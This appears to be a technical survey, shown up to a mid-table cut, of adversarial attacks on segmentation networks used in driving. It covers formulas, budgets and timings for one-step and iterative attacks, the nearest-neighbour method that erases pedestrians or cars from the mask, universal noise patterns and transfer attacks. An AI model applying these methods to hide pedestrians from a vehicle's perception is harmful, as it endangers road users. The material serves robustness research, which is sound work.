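| Least-likely-class, one step | 19.7% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| Untargeted, iterative | 56.7% | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| Least-likely-class, iterative | 64.3% | 82.5% | 91.7% |

A larger budget did not raise the one-step attacks' success rate on this dataset, but it did on Cityscapes with the same architecture. This supports part of what Arnab and colleagues reported, since a single large step does seem to work differently on street scenes. Even on Cityscapes, though, the one-step attacks did not outperform the iterative attack.

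### What could explain the disagreement

The range of budgets explains part of the disagreement. Maag and colleagues stopped at ε = 16, and the one-step attack did more damage on all six older networks only at ε = 32. The two groups' results conflict mainly at ε = 8 and 16. They hardly differ at ε = 4, where the iterative least-likely-class attack did more damage on four of the six older networks and was behind by only 0.3 and 1.1 points on the other two.

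The choice of score could matter there, because mIoU and APSR can rank two attacks in opposite orders. Suppose an attack makes the network label an entire street scene as road, and road covers 36% of the pixels. The road class then has an IoU of 0.36 and the other 18 classes have 0, so the mIoU is 0.36/19, or 1.9%, which is also PSPNet's score after one step at ε = 32. The APSR in this example is only 64%, because the road pixels are still labelled correctly.

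Now suppose that a different attack spreads its errors evenly, so that each class keeps its true area in the mask but has an IoU of only 0.088. The mIoU is then 8.8%, the same as PSPNet's score after the iterative attack. Because the areas are equal, the correct share c of each class satisfies c/(2 − c) = 0.088, which gives c = 0.16, so 84% of the pixels are wrong. The all-road mask is worse by mIoU, but the evenly scrambled mask is worse by APSR. It is conjecture that real attacked masks differ in this way, because none of these studies reports both scores for the same one-step and iterative attacks.

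Some evidence suggests that the score is not the main cause. Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*, compared FGSM with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack that starts from a random point within the budget. They measured mIoU on A2D2, a dataset of urban and motorway driving with 38 classes. Both attacks were untargeted, with ε = 0.05, or about 13 grey levels if the colour values run from 0 to 1. FGSM cut the mIoU of their DeepLabv3+ from 39.4% to 8.3%, and PGD cut it to 1.0%. For FRRN, an older residual network, mIoU was 50.3% on clean images, 5.4% under FGSM and 0.35% under PGD. PGD reduced mIoU more than FGSM did on all 18 networks and combinations of networks tested.

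So measuring damage by mIoU on driving scenes doesn't automatically make single-step attacks look stronger than iterative ones. Arnab and colleagues' tables also imply this, since the iterative attacks did more damage by the same measure on all six networks at ε = 2. But the A2D2 experiment changed the dataset, the networks and the way of taking steps all at once, and it didn't include a least-likely-class attack. It rules out mIoU always giving single-step attacks the advantage, but the metric may still contribute to that advantage at high perturbation budgets.

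Another possible explanation is that the attack takes too few steps. An iterative attack could reach the image that FGSM produces at ε = 32 by taking 32 small steps in the same direction. If it leaves the network with a higher mIoU than FGSM does, it has missed a more harmful perturbation within its budget. The rule from Kurakin and colleagues gives 36 steps at ε = 32, so a colour value can take only two steps in the wrong direction and still reach the limit, and many will stop short. Pavlitska and colleagues used larger steps, and their ten steps could cover roughly twice the budget.

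However, the rule leaves even less room for error at ε = 4, where it gives five steps and a single wrong one is too many, yet the iterative attack mostly won there. Maag and colleagues used the same rule and step size as Arnab and colleagues, so their attacks took the same number of steps at these three budgets. A shortage of steps therefore can't explain why the two groups disagree, although it may help to explain the reversal at ε = 32. Giving the iterative attack a few hundred steps on the older networks would test this.

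Some of the single step's damage at ε = 32 may also come from the amount of noise it adds. It changes almost every colour value by an eighth of the full range, and a network trained on clean daytime photographs might fail on noise that strong whatever its direction. This is also conjecture. Testing random signs at the same ε would separate the effect of the noise from that of the gradient, but neither Arnab and colleagues nor Bär and colleagues report such a test.

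The choice of network clearly affects the result. With the same dataset, score, budget and number of steps, the one-step least-likely-class attack at ε = 8 was ahead on ENet, ICNet and PSPNet, which have residual connections, and behind on the three VGG-based networks. Residual connections can't be the whole reason, because the newer networks on which the iterative attack was ahead also have them. The reduced image size is also an unlikely cause. Most of the older networks were trained on full-size crops and lost accuracy on halved images, but ENet was trained at half size and still showed the reversal at ε = 32, and Maag and colleagues halved their images too.

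The disagreement at ε = 8 and 16 probably comes mainly from the newer networks, and possibly also from the choice of score. This explanation was reached by elimination, because none of these studies ran an old and a new network through the same attacks with both scores. A practical way to estimate how badly a network can fail is to run both the single-step and iterative versions of the attack and take the lower result. On ICNet at ε = 8, the iterative attack left an mIoU of 8.9%, while the single-step attack left only 3.4%.

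### Transformers and newer tests

In the comparison by Maag and colleagues, the two transformer networks were often more robust than the three convolutional ones, and SegFormer tended to be more robust than SETR. None of the convolutional networks was consistently more robust than the others. All five networks were still vulnerable, and most of the attacks aimed at corrupting the whole mask changed it heavily.

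Stronger attacks leave little of this advantage. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests 76 trained segmentation networks on four datasets against PGD and two variants designed for segmentation, all untargeted iterative attacks. At ε = 8 and 20 steps, almost all the networks failed so completely that their scores no longer allowed a meaningful comparison between designs. SegFormer wasn't robust either, though with a large version of its encoder it held up to some extent when the attacks limited the total size of the perturbation (its Euclidean length) instead of the change at each colour value.

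Transformers had a much clearer lead on ordinary image corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and snow. That matters for a car in bad weather, but robustness to corruptions was only weakly related to robustness to attacks in the benchmark, and the two showed no clear relation under the usual per-value budget. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, for its main analysis, but reports that results correlate strongly across datasets. It also reports a strong correlation between mIoU and pixel accuracy, which is further evidence against the metric explanation, though only for iterative attacks.

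*FSPGD* (2025) mainly studies attacks without access to the target network, but it also reports white-box results for versions of PSPNet and DeepLabv3. Ordinary PGD reduced their mIoU to between 7.7% and 10.1%, and the best of the attacks designed for segmentation reduced it to between 1.7% and 2.9%. These attacks are untargeted, so the results are not directly comparable with the least-likely-class figures. They do suggest that a stronger attack could have reduced the older networks' mIoU below the 5% to 17% they kept at ε = 8.

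## How does the nearest-neighbour attack erase pedestrians or cars?

The nearest-neighbour attack uses the same iterative update as the least-likely-class attack but a different target mask. This target is the network's own output, with the pixels of one class, such as pedestrians, relabelled to match their surroundings.

Fischer and colleagues, at Bosch and the University of Freiburg, described this mask in a short workshop paper in 2017 but did not name it. In a longer paper the same year, Metzen and colleagues called it a "dynamic target segmentation" and gave the example of an attacker who hides pedestrians to deceive an emergency braking system. Bär and colleagues, at the Technical University of Braunschweig and Volkswagen, introduced the name dynamic nearest-neighbour method (DNNM).

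### Building the target mask

The attacker chooses a class o to hide and then takes five steps:

1. Run the network on the clean image to get the predicted mask m(x).
2. Find every pixel with the label o.
3. Give each of these pixels the label of the closest pixel that has a different label.
4. Keep the labels of all other pixels.
5. Use the result as the target mask t in the iterative update.

As a formula, the target label of pixel i is:

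$$t_i = \begin{cases} m_i(x) & \text{if } m_i(x) \neq o \\ m_{j^*(i)}(x) & \text{if } m_i(x) = o \end{cases} \qquad j^*(i) = \operatorname{argmin}_{j:\, m_j(x) \neq o} \|i - j\|^2$$

Here j*(i) is the closest pixel to i, in a straight line, among those with a label other than o.

Take a row of seven pixels in which a person stands between a building and a road:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
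|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mask | building | building | person | person | person | road | road |
| Distance to building | | | 1 | 2 | 3 | | |
| Distance to road | | | 3 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Target mask | building | building | building | building or road | road | road | road |

Pixel 3 becomes building and pixel 5 becomes road. Pixel 4 is two pixels away from both the nearest building pixel and the nearest road pixel. The formula has no rule for ties, so the class pixel 4 receives depends on the order in which the attacker's program searches. This hardly matters in a real image, where such ties form at most a thin line through the gap.

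In two dimensions the closest pixel can also lie above, below or diagonally. In the next example, a person (P) stands in front of a building (B) and on a pavement (S), with a single pixel of traffic sign (T) beside them:

| Row | Clean mask | Target mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B B B B B B | B B B B B B |
| 2 | B P P P P B | B B B B B B |
| 3 | B P P P P B | B B B B B B |
| 4 | B P P P P T | B B B T T T |
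| 5 | S P P P P S | S S S S S S |
| 6 | S P P P P S | S S S S S S |
| 7 | S S S S S S | S S S S S S |

Most of the fill is convincing. The line between building and pavement now runs straight across the gap, as it probably would if nobody were standing there. But in row 4, the two person pixels on the right are closest to the traffic sign, so they take its label and the sign grows from one pixel to three.

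### Where the fill looks wrong

The traffic sign grows because the fill uses only the labels along the edge of the gap. The label of a small object on that edge can therefore spread to the middle of the gap.

The effect is much stronger when the hidden class surrounds the small object. Suppose a person 10 pixels wide and 30 high is standing on the balcony of a building that extends 40 pixels around them in every direction. If an attacker hides the building, the person's label spreads 20 pixels outwards on all sides, and the region labelled as a person grows from 300 pixels to about 3,150.

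In *Fast Category-Hidden Adversarial Attack Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested the nearest-neighbour method on Cityscapes. When they hid buildings, the people in the mask became many times larger. The method worked well for hiding people, who cover a small area.

They also found that the fill enlarges mistakes in the clean mask. If the network puts a few wrong labels next to a person, the fill copies them into the gap. This weakness matters because segmentation networks tend to be least certain at the edges of objects, which is where the fill gets all its labels.

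A related problem is that Cityscapes has separate classes for people on foot and riders. If the network labels a few pixels along a pedestrian's outline as rider, the fill can extend that label across part of the body. The mask would then still show a human on the road, so an attacker would do better to hide both classes.

The method also needs a scene with several classes. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* did not test it on Pascal VOC because many photographs in that dataset show only one object, or several of the same class.

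### Why the target comes from the prediction

Metzen and colleagues base the target on the network's prediction because, as with FGSM, an attacker doesn't have the correct labels. Fischer and colleagues add that they want to fool the network relative to its actual prediction.

The attack bases its target mask on the network's prediction, so every pixel outside the hidden class already has its target label. The correct labels would be a poor basis even if the attacker had them, because the attack would have to correct all the network's mistakes as well as hide the pedestrians. The DeepLabv3+ network that Maag and Fischer attacked mislabels 6.84% of the pixels in clean Cityscapes images, or about 36,000 pixels in a half-size image.

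This choice also determines which pedestrians the attack hides. The attack does nothing about people the network already misses, and it removes false detections, such as a poster that the network labels as a person.

### Fixed and dynamic target masks

An attacker could instead use the same false mask for every frame. Metzen and colleagues call this a static target segmentation and suggest it for a surveillance camera that doesn't move. For example, the attacker could store the network's prediction for an image of an empty jewellery shop and make the network output it again while burglars are inside.

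On a moving car, the stored mask soon stops matching the scene. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres each second, so a mask from one second ago shows the road from 14 metres further back. Bär and colleagues therefore consider this attack suitable only while the vehicle is stationary, and call it the stationary segmentation mask method (SSMM). In their version, the false mask comes from another image in the dataset.

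A nearest-neighbour mask changes with each new prediction. Consecutive frames of a drive produce similar predictions, and Bär and colleagues point out that the false masks are therefore similar too. A sequence of these masks can follow the car's movement with one class missing throughout. However, the attacker needs a new target for every frame and, in the basic version of the attack, a new perturbation.

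### Weighting the hidden class

The attacker wants to hide the class and leave the rest of the mask unchanged. The rest of the mask usually covers far more pixels than the hidden class. For example, a 500-pixel pedestrian in a half-size image accounts for only about 0.1% of the terms in the plain loss.

This imbalance does little harm at first, because the background pixels already have their target labels and so have a low loss, while the pedestrian pixels have a high one. But noise that removes the pedestrian also disturbs the background. The loss of many background pixels then rises, and their gradients oppose further change.

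Metzen and colleagues therefore introduce a weight ω between 0 and 1. With I_o for the pixels of the hidden class and I_bg for all the others, the loss becomes:

$$J^{\omega}(x, t) = \frac{1}{|I|} \Big\{ \omega \sum_{i \in I_o} J_{\text{cls}}\big(P(\cdot \mid i, x), t_i\big) + (1 - \omega) \sum_{i \in I_{bg}} J_{\text{cls}}\big(P(\cdot \mid i, x), t_i\big) \Big\}$$

The loss counts only the pixels of the class being hidden at ω = 1 and only the background pixels at ω = 0. Setting ω = 0.5 gives half the unweighted loss, which leaves the attack unchanged because the update uses only the sign of the gradient.

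Metzen and colleagues measured the effect of ω with a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that they applied to all the validation images. The second column below is a calculation for the 500-pixel pedestrian and assumes that every pixel has the same loss. The other two columns give the measured results:

| ω | Pedestrian's share of the loss | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
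|---|---|---|---|
| No weight | 0.1% | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 8.6% | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 49% | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 92% | 86% |

Without extra weight on the pedestrian pixels in the loss, the attack left most of them classified as pedestrian. Metzen and colleagues used a weight of 0.9999. It is this high because pedestrians cover far fewer pixels than the background.

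The attack hides more pixels in the last row than in the first, but it also alters many more background pixels. The hidden share rises by 51 percentage points, while the preserved share falls by 10. For an image with a single pedestrian of 500 pixels, that would mean 255 more hidden pixels and about 52,000 more altered background pixels. Noise computed for a single image should cause less of this damage, because it doesn't have to work on any other scene.

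### Dropping the pixels that are already right

The other change to the loss is that it ignores pixels with confidence above 0.75. In the nearest-neighbour attack, this mainly affects the background, where a good network is usually confident and every pixel starts with its target label.

Suppose that raising one colour value by one grey level lowers the loss at one pedestrian pixel by 0.5 and raises it by 0.02 at each of 100 background pixels. There are three ways to add this up:

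- **Plain loss.** The sum is −0.5 + 2.0 = +1.5. The attack lowers the colour value, which makes the pedestrian pixel harder to hide.
- **With ω = 0.9999.** The weighted sum is 0.9999 × (−0.5) + 0.0001 × 2.0, or about −0.5. The attack raises the value.
- **With the cut-off alone.** If 80 of the background pixels are above 0.75, only 20 still count. The sum is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, and the attack again raises the value.

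A background pixel that drops out of the loss returns as soon as the probability of its label falls to 0.75. No other class can then have more than 0.25, so the attack can raise the probability again before the label changes. A large step can still change the label before the pixel returns to the loss.

Fischer and colleagues did not use the weight or the cut-off, and Bär and colleagues describe the attack without them. Nearest-neighbour attacks reported in different papers may therefore minimise different losses.

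### Results for single images

Fischer and colleagues measure success by the percentage of hidden-class pixels that change to any other label and the percentage of background pixels that keep their label. Both measures compare the attacked mask with the clean prediction and don't use the correct labels.

The attack was tested on half-size Cityscapes validation images, where it tried to hide the person class from a version of FCN-8s with a clean IoU of 55.5%. Changing each pixel by at most about 10 grey levels, it hid more than 85% of the person pixels on average and preserved more than 97% of the background. The background it failed to preserve could still be up to about 15,700 pixels per image, the area of 31 pedestrians of 500 pixels each.

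The researchers also tested the finished perturbation after removing everything except the part on the person pixels. For a pedestrian of 500 pixels, this leaves noise on 1,500 of the image's 1.57 million colour values. The network still missed a majority of the person pixels in their example image. Over the validation set, the reduced noise preserved the background even better than the full perturbation at small budgets, but hid fewer people. At larger budgets, it hid about as many.

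So the noise on the people themselves produces much of the attack's effect, and the noise around them helps when little noise is allowed. The test probably understates what an attacker could do with noise on the people alone, because Fischer and colleagues computed the perturbation for the whole image and then removed the part outside the people. An attacker who computed noise only for the people from the start could make better use of those 1,500 values.

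Metzen and colleagues also ran per-image attacks on FCN-8s, with a budget of 10, to compare with their universal noise. These attacks achieved both aims "nearly perfectly". This is a clear improvement on the earlier 85%, but the reason is uncertain. Their network was more accurate (64.8%), they took 60 steps where the older rule gives 12 or 13, and they had added the weight and the cut-off. They didn't test these differences one at a time on single images.

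Bär and colleagues tried the attack on ICNet with ε = 10 and a step size of 1. It removed the pedestrians from one Cityscapes image and the cars from another. In both, they found that the other classes were completely preserved and that the nearest-neighbour labels were a good estimate of what the people and cars had covered. Two examples are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that the attack also works on a real-time network and on larger objects.

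### Why the usual success rate is low

The attack pixel success rate (APSR), the share of all pixels with a wrong label, is almost useless for measuring whether this attack succeeds. On DeepLabv3+ it is 6.84% before any attack. Completely hiding a 500-pixel pedestrian and changing nothing else would raise it to at most 6.94%, while an attack that left the pedestrian visible but corrupted the labels of a tenth of the image would raise it to about 16%.

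Maag and Fischer measured a rate of around 15% when they deleted the person class from Cityscapes images, with a budget of 25.5 grey levels and 60 steps. They attributed the low rate to the small number of pixels that the attack is meant to change.

Still, 15% is surprisingly high compared with the clean rate. The increase of about 8 percentage points on DeepLabv3+ is roughly 43,000 pixels per image, or 86 pedestrians of 500 pixels each. People are unlikely to cover that much of an average street scene, so the attack probably damaged much of the background too.

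Maag and colleagues later tested three class-deletion attacks on five networks. One was the nearest-neighbour attack on the person class, with universal noise. The other two used Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), another iterative attack, one to relabel every car as street and the other to relabel every pedestrian as street. All three had relatively low success rates, for the same reason as before.

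Fixed target masks produce misleading rates too. Both studies made networks output the mask of an unrelated street and measured a rate of only about 50%. Street scenes resemble one another, so even the wrong mask often labels road and sky correctly.

### Hidden pixels and missed pedestrians

The share of hidden pixels describes the attack better, but it doesn't indicate how many people were hidden. Suppose an image shows one pedestrian close to the car, covering 20,000 pixels, and nine distant ones covering 500 pixels each. Hiding only the near pedestrian removes 82% of the person pixels but leaves nine of the ten people in the mask, while hiding only the nine distant ones removes 18%.

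If the attack instead hides 85% of each person, 3,000 pixels of the near pedestrian remain, six times as many as a whole distant pedestrian had. A car might still brake for a patch of that size. Only 75 pixels of each distant pedestrian remain, and later software might discard them as noise. None of these segmentation studies tested how a driving system would treat such remnants.

The measure also counts a pixel as hidden whatever its new label is. A pedestrian whose pixels all change from person to rider therefore counts as fully hidden, although a car should give way to riders too.

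A safety assessment needs a count of missed people. Research on object detectors can provide one directly because these networks draw a box around each object. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) describes an attack that replaces the pedestrians in a video with clean patches from earlier frames. With a YOLO detector, it reduced the number of detections by 97.59% at 1280 × 720 pixels and by 91.21% at 1920 × 1080. At the higher resolution, the detector found more pedestrians, and for some of them no clean patch was available. Because this attack replaces whole regions of the image, its results are weak evidence about the effects of small perturbations.

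### Other ways to hide a class

The simplest alternative is to give every hidden pixel the same label, as Maag and colleagues did with street, so that the attacker doesn't have to search for neighbours. But in the row of seven pixels, the whole gap would become road, including the part next to the building. If a pedestrian's upper body were in front of a wall, the target mask would have a strip of road running up the wall.

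An attacker with access to the training data can use a backdoor attack, tampering with the training so that the network later makes a similar substitution. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) calls backdoor attacks of this type object-to-background attacks and gives the example of a vehicle labelled as road surface. Most earlier backdoor research on segmentation concentrated on this type.

Zhu and colleagues avoid the search for neighbours by working with the network's scores for each class. They propose two methods:

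- The dot-based method looks at each pixel separately. It adds the hidden class's score to the highest score among the other classes and then sets the hidden class to zero. A person pixel therefore takes its second most likely label.
- The line-based method treats each row of the image as a unit. It finds the class with the highest total score in that row, apart from the hidden one, and transfers the hidden class's scores to it.

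In the row of seven pixels, the line-based method would fill the entire gap with building or road, whichever had the higher total. Zhu and colleagues justify this by noting that labels in street scenes often continue sideways. They found that this method produced the most natural masks of the three, while the dot-based method left holes and broken edges when it hid large areas.

They compared the methods on Cityscapes with a U-Net, a common segmentation network. They reduced the images to 256 × 256 pixels and merged the labels into five categories. Each attack continued until no pixel of the hidden class remained, so the comparison concerns time and noise. The table gives the average time in seconds, followed by the mean squared size of the noise:

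| Hidden category | Nearest neighbour | Dot-based | Line-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.683 / 1.91 | 0.704 / 2.23 | 0.497 / 2.28 |
| Vehicles | 4.716 / 6.36 | 2.436 / 7.01 | 2.695 / 6.28 |
| Buildings | 12.284 / 26.74 | 6.151 / 25.11 | 5.229 / 23.39 |

For hiding people, the nearest-neighbour attack needed the least noise of the methods Zhu and colleagues compared, and it was slightly faster than the dot-based one. This contradicts their conclusion that their own methods are always more effective and efficient than the nearest-neighbour method. The new methods were clearly faster only for vehicles and buildings. The size of the target also made a large difference. With the nearest-neighbour method, hiding vehicles took more than three times as much noise as hiding people, and hiding buildings took 14 times as much.

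The new methods outperformed the nearest-neighbour attack in a test on Pascal VOC with very small steps of 0.1. To hide people, the nearest-neighbour attack needed 32 steps on average, while the dot-based attack needed 14 and added about a third as much noise. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the targets. A nearest-neighbour target assigns a probability of 1 to one class at each pixel, so the loss also pushes background pixels towards complete certainty. The new methods' targets keep the network's original scores for the background, so those pixels need no change.

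The confidence cut-off addresses the same problem. Zhu and colleagues don't mention using it in their nearest-neighbour attack, so the version they compared their methods with may be weaker than the one from Metzen and colleagues.

Chen, Wang and Crandall (2022), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, also replace each hidden label with the second most likely one, because they consider a search for neighbouring labels too slow. They hide people and riders. They train a second network, the generator, which takes an image and outputs a perturbation of at most 10 grey levels, so they don't have to compute a gradient for every new image.

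Against FCN-8s on Cityscapes, the standard generator changed 74.71% of the targeted pixels as intended and preserved 91.40% of the others. The masks still contained some patches labelled as person. On two other driving datasets, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas, the generator changed 67% and 68% of the targeted pixels and preserved 97% and 96% of the rest. These results are weaker than those of Fischer and colleagues, who attacked the same type of network with about the same budget but optimised the noise for each image.

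The attack is difficult partly because the generator has to recognise where the people are before it can hide them, so Chen and colleagues also trained it to segment the image. Without this extra task, the share of changed pixels on Cityscapes fell from 74.71% to 62.87%. Using a larger generator helped more. The standard generator is only 4% of the size of the network it attacks, while a generator almost twice the size of that network changed 96.34% of the targeted pixels.

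## How much computation and knowledge do the attacks need?

Each step of an iterative attack takes one forward pass, which runs the image through the network to get the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value. Taking signs, adding and clipping need very little computation by comparison, so the total computation is roughly that of the two passes multiplied by the number of steps.

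The one-step least-likely-class attack needs one forward and one backward pass, because the network's output on the clean image gives both the target classes and the loss. The iterative version at ε = 8 needs ten of each. With the rounding that Bär and colleagues use, the nearest-neighbour attack at ε = 10 needs twelve of each, plus one forward pass to build the target mask. An attacker can avoid this extra pass by building the mask from the first step's forward pass, which also uses the clean image.

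The nearest-neighbour attack also has to search for neighbours, which Chen and colleagues considered too slow. Comparing every pixel of a 500-pixel pedestrian with every other pixel of a half-size image would take about 262 million distance calculations. Standard distance-transform algorithms avoid this by finding all the nearest labels in a few sweeps over the image, so the search needn't be a serious obstacle.

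The earliest attack on deep image classifiers was far more expensive. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation r that produces the attacker's label t:

$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\|_2 + J(x + r,\, t)$$

The constant c sets how much weight the perturbation's size has relative to the loss. Solving this optimisation problem with L-BFGS, a general optimisation algorithm, takes several minutes per attack, according to Arnab and colleagues. The sign-based attacks are faster because they accept any perturbation within the size limit and stop after a set number of steps.

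### Twelve steps against a 20-frame camera

Bär and colleagues ran ICNet on full-size Cityscapes images at about 19 frames per second on a Tesla P100, a data-centre graphics card. One forward pass therefore took about 53 milliseconds. If a backward pass takes twice as long, which is a common rule of thumb for training, one attack step takes about 158 milliseconds. The attacks would then take these times on that card:

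| Attack | Steps | Estimated time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Least-likely-class, one step | 1 | 0.16 s |
| Least-likely-class, iterative, ε = 8 | 10 | 1.6 s |
| Nearest-neighbour, ε = 10 | 12 | 1.9 s |
| Nearest-neighbour with the 60 steps of Metzen and colleagues | 60 | 9.5 s |

A camera running at 20 frames per second, the example that Bär and colleagues give, delivers a new image every 50 milliseconds. During the 1.9 seconds of the nearest-neighbour attack, 38 new frames arrive, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 26 metres. So the attack is cheap for a single image, but on this hardware it couldn't run live. (At 19 frames per second, ICNet itself didn't quite keep up with such a camera.)

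The rule of thumb probably overestimates an attacker's computing time. In training, the backward pass computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer, but an attacker needs only the input gradients. Without the weight gradients, a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, and the twelve steps take about 1.3 seconds. The other card that Bär and colleagues used, a GTX 1080Ti, ran ICNet at 26 frames per second, so the twelve steps would take 1.4 seconds even under the rule of thumb. Both times are far longer than 50 milliseconds.

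The hardware would have to run the network at about 720 frames per second to fit twelve steps into one camera frame under the same assumption. A single step would need about 60 frames per second, roughly three times the speed of the P100. One step may be enough to ruin ICNet's mask, because the one-step least-likely-class attack at ε = 8 reduced its mIoU to 3.4%. Ruining the mask in real time is therefore much closer to practical than erasing a single class.

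*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports timings on newer hardware, a machine with two A100 cards. The attacks ran for ten iterations by default. PGD, the standard iterative attack, processed 2.86 Cityscapes images per second, or one every 0.35 seconds. A camera still captures seven frames in that time. The network was a version of FCN on a ResNet base, so this isn't a direct comparison with ICNet.

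The same timings suggest that the cards could run the attacks faster. Song and colleagues' attack computes gradients for five altered copies of the image in every iteration, yet it processed 2.19 images per second, only 23% fewer than PGD. (They describe the difference as no more than 6%, which doesn't match their own figures.) If computing gradients had taken up most of the time, computing five times as many should have slowed the attack much more, unless the cards processed the copies in parallel. A program written for speed might therefore take considerably less than 0.35 seconds per image, though none of these measurements shows an iterative attack keeping up with a camera that records 20 frames per second.

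Because consecutive frames look alike, an attacker could also start each frame's perturbation from the previous frame's and add only a step or two. If this worked, it would reduce the computation several-fold, but none of these papers tests it.

### One noise pattern for every frame

A universal perturbation is a single noise pattern that the attacker computes before the drive and then adds to every camera frame without running the network. Bär and colleagues regard this as the more relevant threat for driving, because computing a new perturbation for each incoming image is hard.

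Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues created the first universal perturbations, which were for image classifiers. Their method goes through a set of training images one at a time and adjusts the perturbation whenever the current image still gets its original label. The attacker can't choose the wrong label. Metzen and colleagues expected the method to need many training images when the images are high-resolution, because the perturbation has as many adjustable values as the image.

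Their own method keeps the iterative update but averages the gradient over m training images, each with its own target mask:

$$\Xi_{n+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{\epsilon}\Big\{\Xi_n - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_x J^{\omega}\big(x^{(k)} + \Xi_n,\, t^{(k)}\big)\Big)\Big\}$$

Here Ξ is the shared pattern, x⁽ᵏ⁾ the k-th training image and t⁽ᵏ⁾ its target mask. Because the pattern is shared, pixels now compete across images as well as within each one. Suppose that raising one colour value lowers the loss by 0.3 on one image and raises it by 0.1 on each of two others. The average change is −0.03, so the attack raises that value for all three images, although this increases the loss on two of them.

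To hide pedestrians, Metzen and colleagues used the 1,700 Cityscapes training images that contain them, with nearest-neighbour target masks and 60 iterations, for a total of 102,000 forward and backward passes. At the ICNet speed estimated above, the computation would take about four and a half hours on one P100, but the real figure will differ because they attacked FCN-8s on half-size images. Attacking frames one by one, with twelve steps each, would require as many passes for 8,500 frames, or about seven minutes of driving.

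The training images need no labels, because the target masks come from the network's predictions. An attacker with the network's weights could use any suitable road footage. Metzen and colleagues note that an attacker who has to query someone else's system for predictions may want to use fewer images, because querying costs money and risks identification.

### Tiling against overfitting

A pattern for a half-size image (1024 × 512 pixels) has 1.57 million adjustable values, enough to fit peculiarities of the training images that don't recur elsewhere. Metzen and colleagues reduce this number by computing a smaller tile and repeating it across the image. Their standard tile is 512 × 512 pixels, so two side by side fill the image. This halves the number of values, and each value has to work in two places in every training image.

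They tested the finished pattern on the validation images, which had played no part in computing it. For the nearest-neighbour target, the budget had this effect:

| Budget ε | Pedestrian pixels hidden, training | Background kept, training | Pedestrian pixels hidden, unseen | Background kept, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 95% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 93% | 84% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 100% | 87% | 92% | 86% |
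| 20 | 100% | 89% | 93% | 87% |

At ε = 2, the pattern hides fewer than half of the pedestrian pixels even on the training images, so the noise limit itself is too low. At ε = 10, it hides all of them on the training images and 92% on unseen images, and the remaining 8% is due to overfitting. Doubling the limit to ε = 20 hardly reduces this gap, and the extra noise mostly preserves slightly more of the background.

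Using more training images or smaller tiles hid more pedestrian pixels in unseen images, which fits the overfitting explanation. But smaller tiles also damaged more of the background. Choosing the weight ω on the hidden class involves a similar trade-off.

A universal pattern that keeps 86% of the background still changes the labels of roughly 73,000 pixels in a half-size frame. This is its main drawback, since noise computed separately for each image achieved both aims almost perfectly on the same network. The background losses were about as large on the training images as on unseen ones, so overfitting can't explain them. Metzen and colleagues suspect a limitation of the optimisation, which a better method might remove.

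The Cityscapes pattern also worked on CamVid, an older dataset of driving scenes, without any fine-tuning. It hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background, each only about 7 percentage points lower than on Cityscapes. The attacker therefore doesn't need footage from the camera under attack.

The same method can make the network predict one fixed mask for every image. Metzen and colleagues used the labels of a street scene in Mönchengladbach as the target for all 2,975 training images, with no tiling. On unseen images, 60.9% of the pixels took the intended label at ε = 2, 80.3% at ε = 5, 91.0% at ε = 10 and 96.3% at ε = 20. The noise shows traces of the target scene, with horizontal and vertical edges where the mask has buildings and fences. When Metzen and colleagues gave FCN-8s the noise alone, it produced a mask that strongly resembled the target. The noise evidently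 works by adding faint features that outweigh the much stronger features of the real street.

### Noise from the weights alone

Fast Feature Fool, a method by Mopuri and colleagues, computes a universal pattern without any images. The attacker feeds only the noise r into the network and adjusts it to make the activations, the intermediate outputs of the layers, as large as possible. Bär and colleagues give the loss as:

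$$J(r) = -\log \prod_{\ell} \|f_\ell(r)\|_2$$

Here f_ℓ(r) is the activations of layer ℓ, and the budget limits the noise r as before. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so doubling any layer's activations lowers the loss by the same amount, and layers with naturally large activations don't dominate. When the attacker adds the noise to a photograph, it causes unusually strong activations that mask those of the scene.

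Bär and colleagues computed such a pattern for ICNet with ε = 10 and added it to Cityscapes validation images. In their four examples, the cars and pedestrians disappeared, but the whole mask was corrupted and no longer looked like a street. The loss contains no target, so the attacker can't choose which classes disappear.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists Fast Feature Fool and a related method, GD-UAP, as ways to generate universal perturbations independently of data. The attacker still needs the network's weights to compute the activations and their gradients, and a carmaker is unlikely to share the weights.

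### Attacking a network with unknown weights

An attacker without the weights can compute the perturbation on another network, the surrogate, and hope that it transfers. Metzen and colleagues computed their fixed-mask pattern on FCN-8s and added it to the input of PSPNet. This cut PSPNet's IoU on Cityscapes from 75.8% to 8.8%, as much damage as many white-box attacks do. But the IoU between PSPNet's output and the intended mask was only 9.5%, so the attack did not make PSPNet produce that mask.

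Perturbations for individual images transferred much less well in the tests by Arnab and colleagues. They computed them at ε = 8 on Pascal VOC, using a full-size version of DeepLab on a ResNet base as the surrogate. The table gives the mIoU ratio, in per cent, of each network they then attacked:

| Network attacked | FGSM, one step | Least-likely-class, iterative |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 37.7 | 15.5 |
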